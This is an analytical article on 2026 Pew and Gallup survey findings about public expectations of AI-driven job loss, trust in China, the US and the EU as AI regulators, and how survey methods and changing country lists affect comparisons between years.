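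The expectation of job loss was more common in high-income than in middle-income countries, as Southern (2026), in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, noted. Part of a gap like this can come from people who have no opinion. In Hungary 27% chose none of the three outcomes, compared with 14% in the United States. Among people who did choose one, the shares expecting fewer jobs were:

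Hungary: 50 ÷ (50 + 17 + 6) ≈ 68%

United States: 71 ÷ (71 + 10 + 5) ≈ 83%

The gap between the two countries shrinks from 21 points to about 14, so uncertainty accounts for roughly a third of it.

Fagan gave Euronews a related explanation, according to The News International. Fagan said that people in richer countries are more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and that those who know more about it are more likely to expect job losses. This is plausible, but people who have barely heard of AI may just be more likely to answer "not sure". Richer countries also have more office workers, whose jobs AI may affect sooner. South Korea doesn't fit the explanation well, unless awareness there has risen sharply since 2025. It tied for the highest share expecting job losses, but only 21% of South Koreans had heard a lot about AI that year.

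South Korea also shows how different this question is from the concerned-or-excited one. In 2025 only 16% of adults there were mainly concerned, and most were equally concerned and excited. Many South Koreans apparently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs but are still partly excited about it. The jobs question doesn't measure how many jobs respondents expect to be lost or whether they think their own is at risk, so someone who expects a slight fall in employment gives the same answer as someone who expects mass unemployment.

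Pew also asked whether AI would widen or narrow the gap between rich and poor. More people expected the gap to widen than to narrow, and this worry was also more common in richer countries, though Horváth notes that many respondents had no firm view.

Euronews' *Fear of AI job loss outweighs AI job creation excitement, study finds* (2026) also ran with a version of its headline in which fear of job losses "now" outweighs hope of new jobs, which suggests a reversal. But Pew has no earlier international figures for this question, and in the United States pessimists already outnumbered optimists by 64% to 5% in 2024.

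### Younger adults

In 2025, older adults in most countries were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned about AI. In the 2026 survey, however, adults under 35 were more likely than older people to expect job losses over the next 20 years in Canada, France, Singapore, Sweden, Indonesia, India and Malaysia, according to The News International. One reason may be that a 25-year-old can expect to work for all of those 20 years, and most 70-year-olds for none of them.

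The two patterns are compatible, because a young person can be enthusiastic about using AI and still expect it to make work harder to find. But the age gap in general concern may be closing. Horváth reports that the share of young people concerned about AI has risen in many places.

### Trust in China, the United States and the EU

After jobs, the most quoted result was about whom people trust to regulate AI. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43% trusted China to do so, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. The News International lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem as places where China was the most trusted.

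In 2025 the median shares trusting each power to regulate AI across 25 countries were 27% for China, 37% for the United States and 53% for the EU. China's move from last place to first in 2026 is much more likely to reflect a change in the countries asked than a rise in trust. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, refers to 12 countries and regions, not 37. Pew would have added 12 places if it kept all 25 from 2025, and none of the places that The News International names was in the earlier survey. Pew therefore probably asked the question only in places where it had not asked it the year before. If so, no country has a figure for both years, and the two surveys cannot show whether trust in any of the three powers rose or fell.

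The change of countries matters a lot here because the 2025 list included nine EU members and several other rich countries that were wary of China. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reported that a median of 60% did not trust China, though some middle-income countries, such as Nigeria, already did.

China was the most trusted regulator in 2026, but no regulator had the trust of most people. China's median across the seven countries was 43%, so in at least four of them no more than 43% of people trusted it. CGTN's headline gives the ranking but omits the low level of trust and the limited set of countries.

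Fagan told Euronews that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries over the past year and that this probably influenced the answers about regulation. That fits the 2025 results, in which trust in a regulator largely followed people's general opinion of it. Views of the United States had also worsened in many countries by 2026.

### What changed since 2025

The report's subtitle describes "growing awareness of AI – and growing concern in some places". Pew Research Center's earlier *AI awareness around the world* (2025) reported medians of 34% who had heard a lot about AI, 47% who had heard a little and 14% who had heard nothing.

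On the question of whether people are concerned or excited about AI, concern rose in Hungary from 2025 to 2026, according to Horváth. It hardly changed in the United States, where about half of adults were mainly concerned in both years. The international medians were 37% mainly concerned and 41% equally concerned and excited in 2026, compared with 34% and 42% in 2025.

Those medians are a poor measure of change, because a rise of 3 points could easily come from the new countries alone. The median of 25 countries is the 13th figure from the bottom, and the median of 37 is the 19th. Suppose Pew kept all 25 countries and nobody in them changed their mind. The new median would be the figure that used to rank 19th if the 12 new countries were all more concerned than the old ones, and the figure that used to rank 7th if they were all less concerned.

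There is some reason to think that adding new countries did not cause the small rise in the median. Concern is more widespread in high-income countries, and if the 12 places asked about regulation are the new ones, seven of them are middle-income. Adding them should have lowered the median, if anything, so the rise is weak evidence that concern grew in some of the original countries, as the subtitle indicates.

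Even a comparison within one country can mislead if the interview method changed, and Pew has switched methods in several countries over the years. In 2025, 19% of Indians were mainly concerned and 26% gave no answer. Imagine that a new method cut the missing answers to 6%, and that the people who now answered had the same mix of views as everyone else:

19% × (0.94 ÷ 0.74) ≈ 24%

Recorded concern would rise by 5 points without any change in opinion. Excitement would rise too, which can help identify the problem. A real shift towards concern should lower the share for at least one of the other two answers.

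### American opinion in June 2026

Pew has a longer record on jobs in the United States, where it asked the same question in 2024 and again between June 22 and 28, 2026. Pew published the overall figures, and Park (2026) covered the differences by age in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

| % of US adults | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expect fewer jobs | 64 | 71 |
| Expect not much difference | 14 | 10 |
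| Expect more jobs | 5 | 5 |
| Not sure | 16 | 14 |
| **Expect fewer jobs, by age** | | |
| 18–29 | 61 | 73 |
| 30–49 | 66 | 74 |
| 50–64 | 69 | 72 |
| 65 and over | 58 | 63 |

The share of people who expected little change shrank, as did the share who were unsure. The share of optimists did not shrink, because there were hardly any to begin with.

The increase was largest among Americans under 30, at 12 points, and Pew Research Center notes that they are now as likely as those aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses. In Canada and France, young adults are more pessimistic than older adults. The 3-point rise among Americans aged 50 to 64 may be sampling error, because even with 1,000 people of that age in each survey, the margin of error on the change would be about 4 points before weighting.

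In 2021, job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans gave for their concern about AI. Many people in Pew's international survey expect job losses, but the jobs question does not measure whether those losses worry them most.

The June survey also asked which country was more advanced in AI. Only 12% of Americans named the United States, while 36% named China and just over half named neither. Pew Research Center (2026) found that men were more likely than women to name the United States (18% and 7%), and Republicans more likely than Democrats (17% and 9%), but China led in all four groups. People who did not use chatbots were more often unsure. These answers concern technical progress and are weak evidence of trust, since an American who thinks China is ahead may find that alarming.

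Fagan probably did not write the analysis of young Americans. Pew files it under its internet team and the September report under its global team. The analysis's page data lists only Park as an author, but this is not conclusive, because the September report's page data lists only Lippert, one of its four authors. It is unclear who wrote the analysis about China, and its subject could fall to either team.

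### Gallup's poll

Five days after Pew's report, Gallup published its own poll of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern, although Western countries were very worried. Positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. Gallup is also one of the firms that direct Pew's interviews abroad, so fieldwork quality is unlikely to explain why its headline was so different from Pew's.

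The two surveys cover the same number of countries by coincidence, and their lists may differ. But that probably doesn't fully explain the difference in their results. In 2025, Pew found more concern than excitement in 23 of 25 countries, while Gallup found a positive lead in all but three of the countries it polled. If Gallup polled more than five of Pew's 25 countries, at least one of them leaned towards concern in Pew's survey and towards optimism in Gallup's.

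Pew's "equally concerned and excited" option may have affected the result, since 41% chose it in the median country. In a country with 37% mainly concerned, 41% equally both and 22% mainly excited, a poll that made the middle group pick a side would show a positive lead only if more than two-thirds of that group chose the positive side. If the poll asked about positive and negative feelings separately, the middle group would count towards both and concern would stay 15 points ahead. Removing the middle option could reverse the result in some countries, but in most of them the middle group would have to split very unevenly for that to happen.

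The subject of the question may matter more. Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life, and "excited" is a strong word. Someone who hopes AI will cure diseases but does not want more of it at work or on their phone could count as an optimist in Gallup's poll and as "more concerned than excited" in Pew's. People can also be optimistic about AI and still expect it to reduce the number of jobs, so Gallup's headline does not contradict Pew's main finding in 2026. The polls do disagree about people's general feelings toward AI, but they disagree least in the West, where both found a lot of worry.
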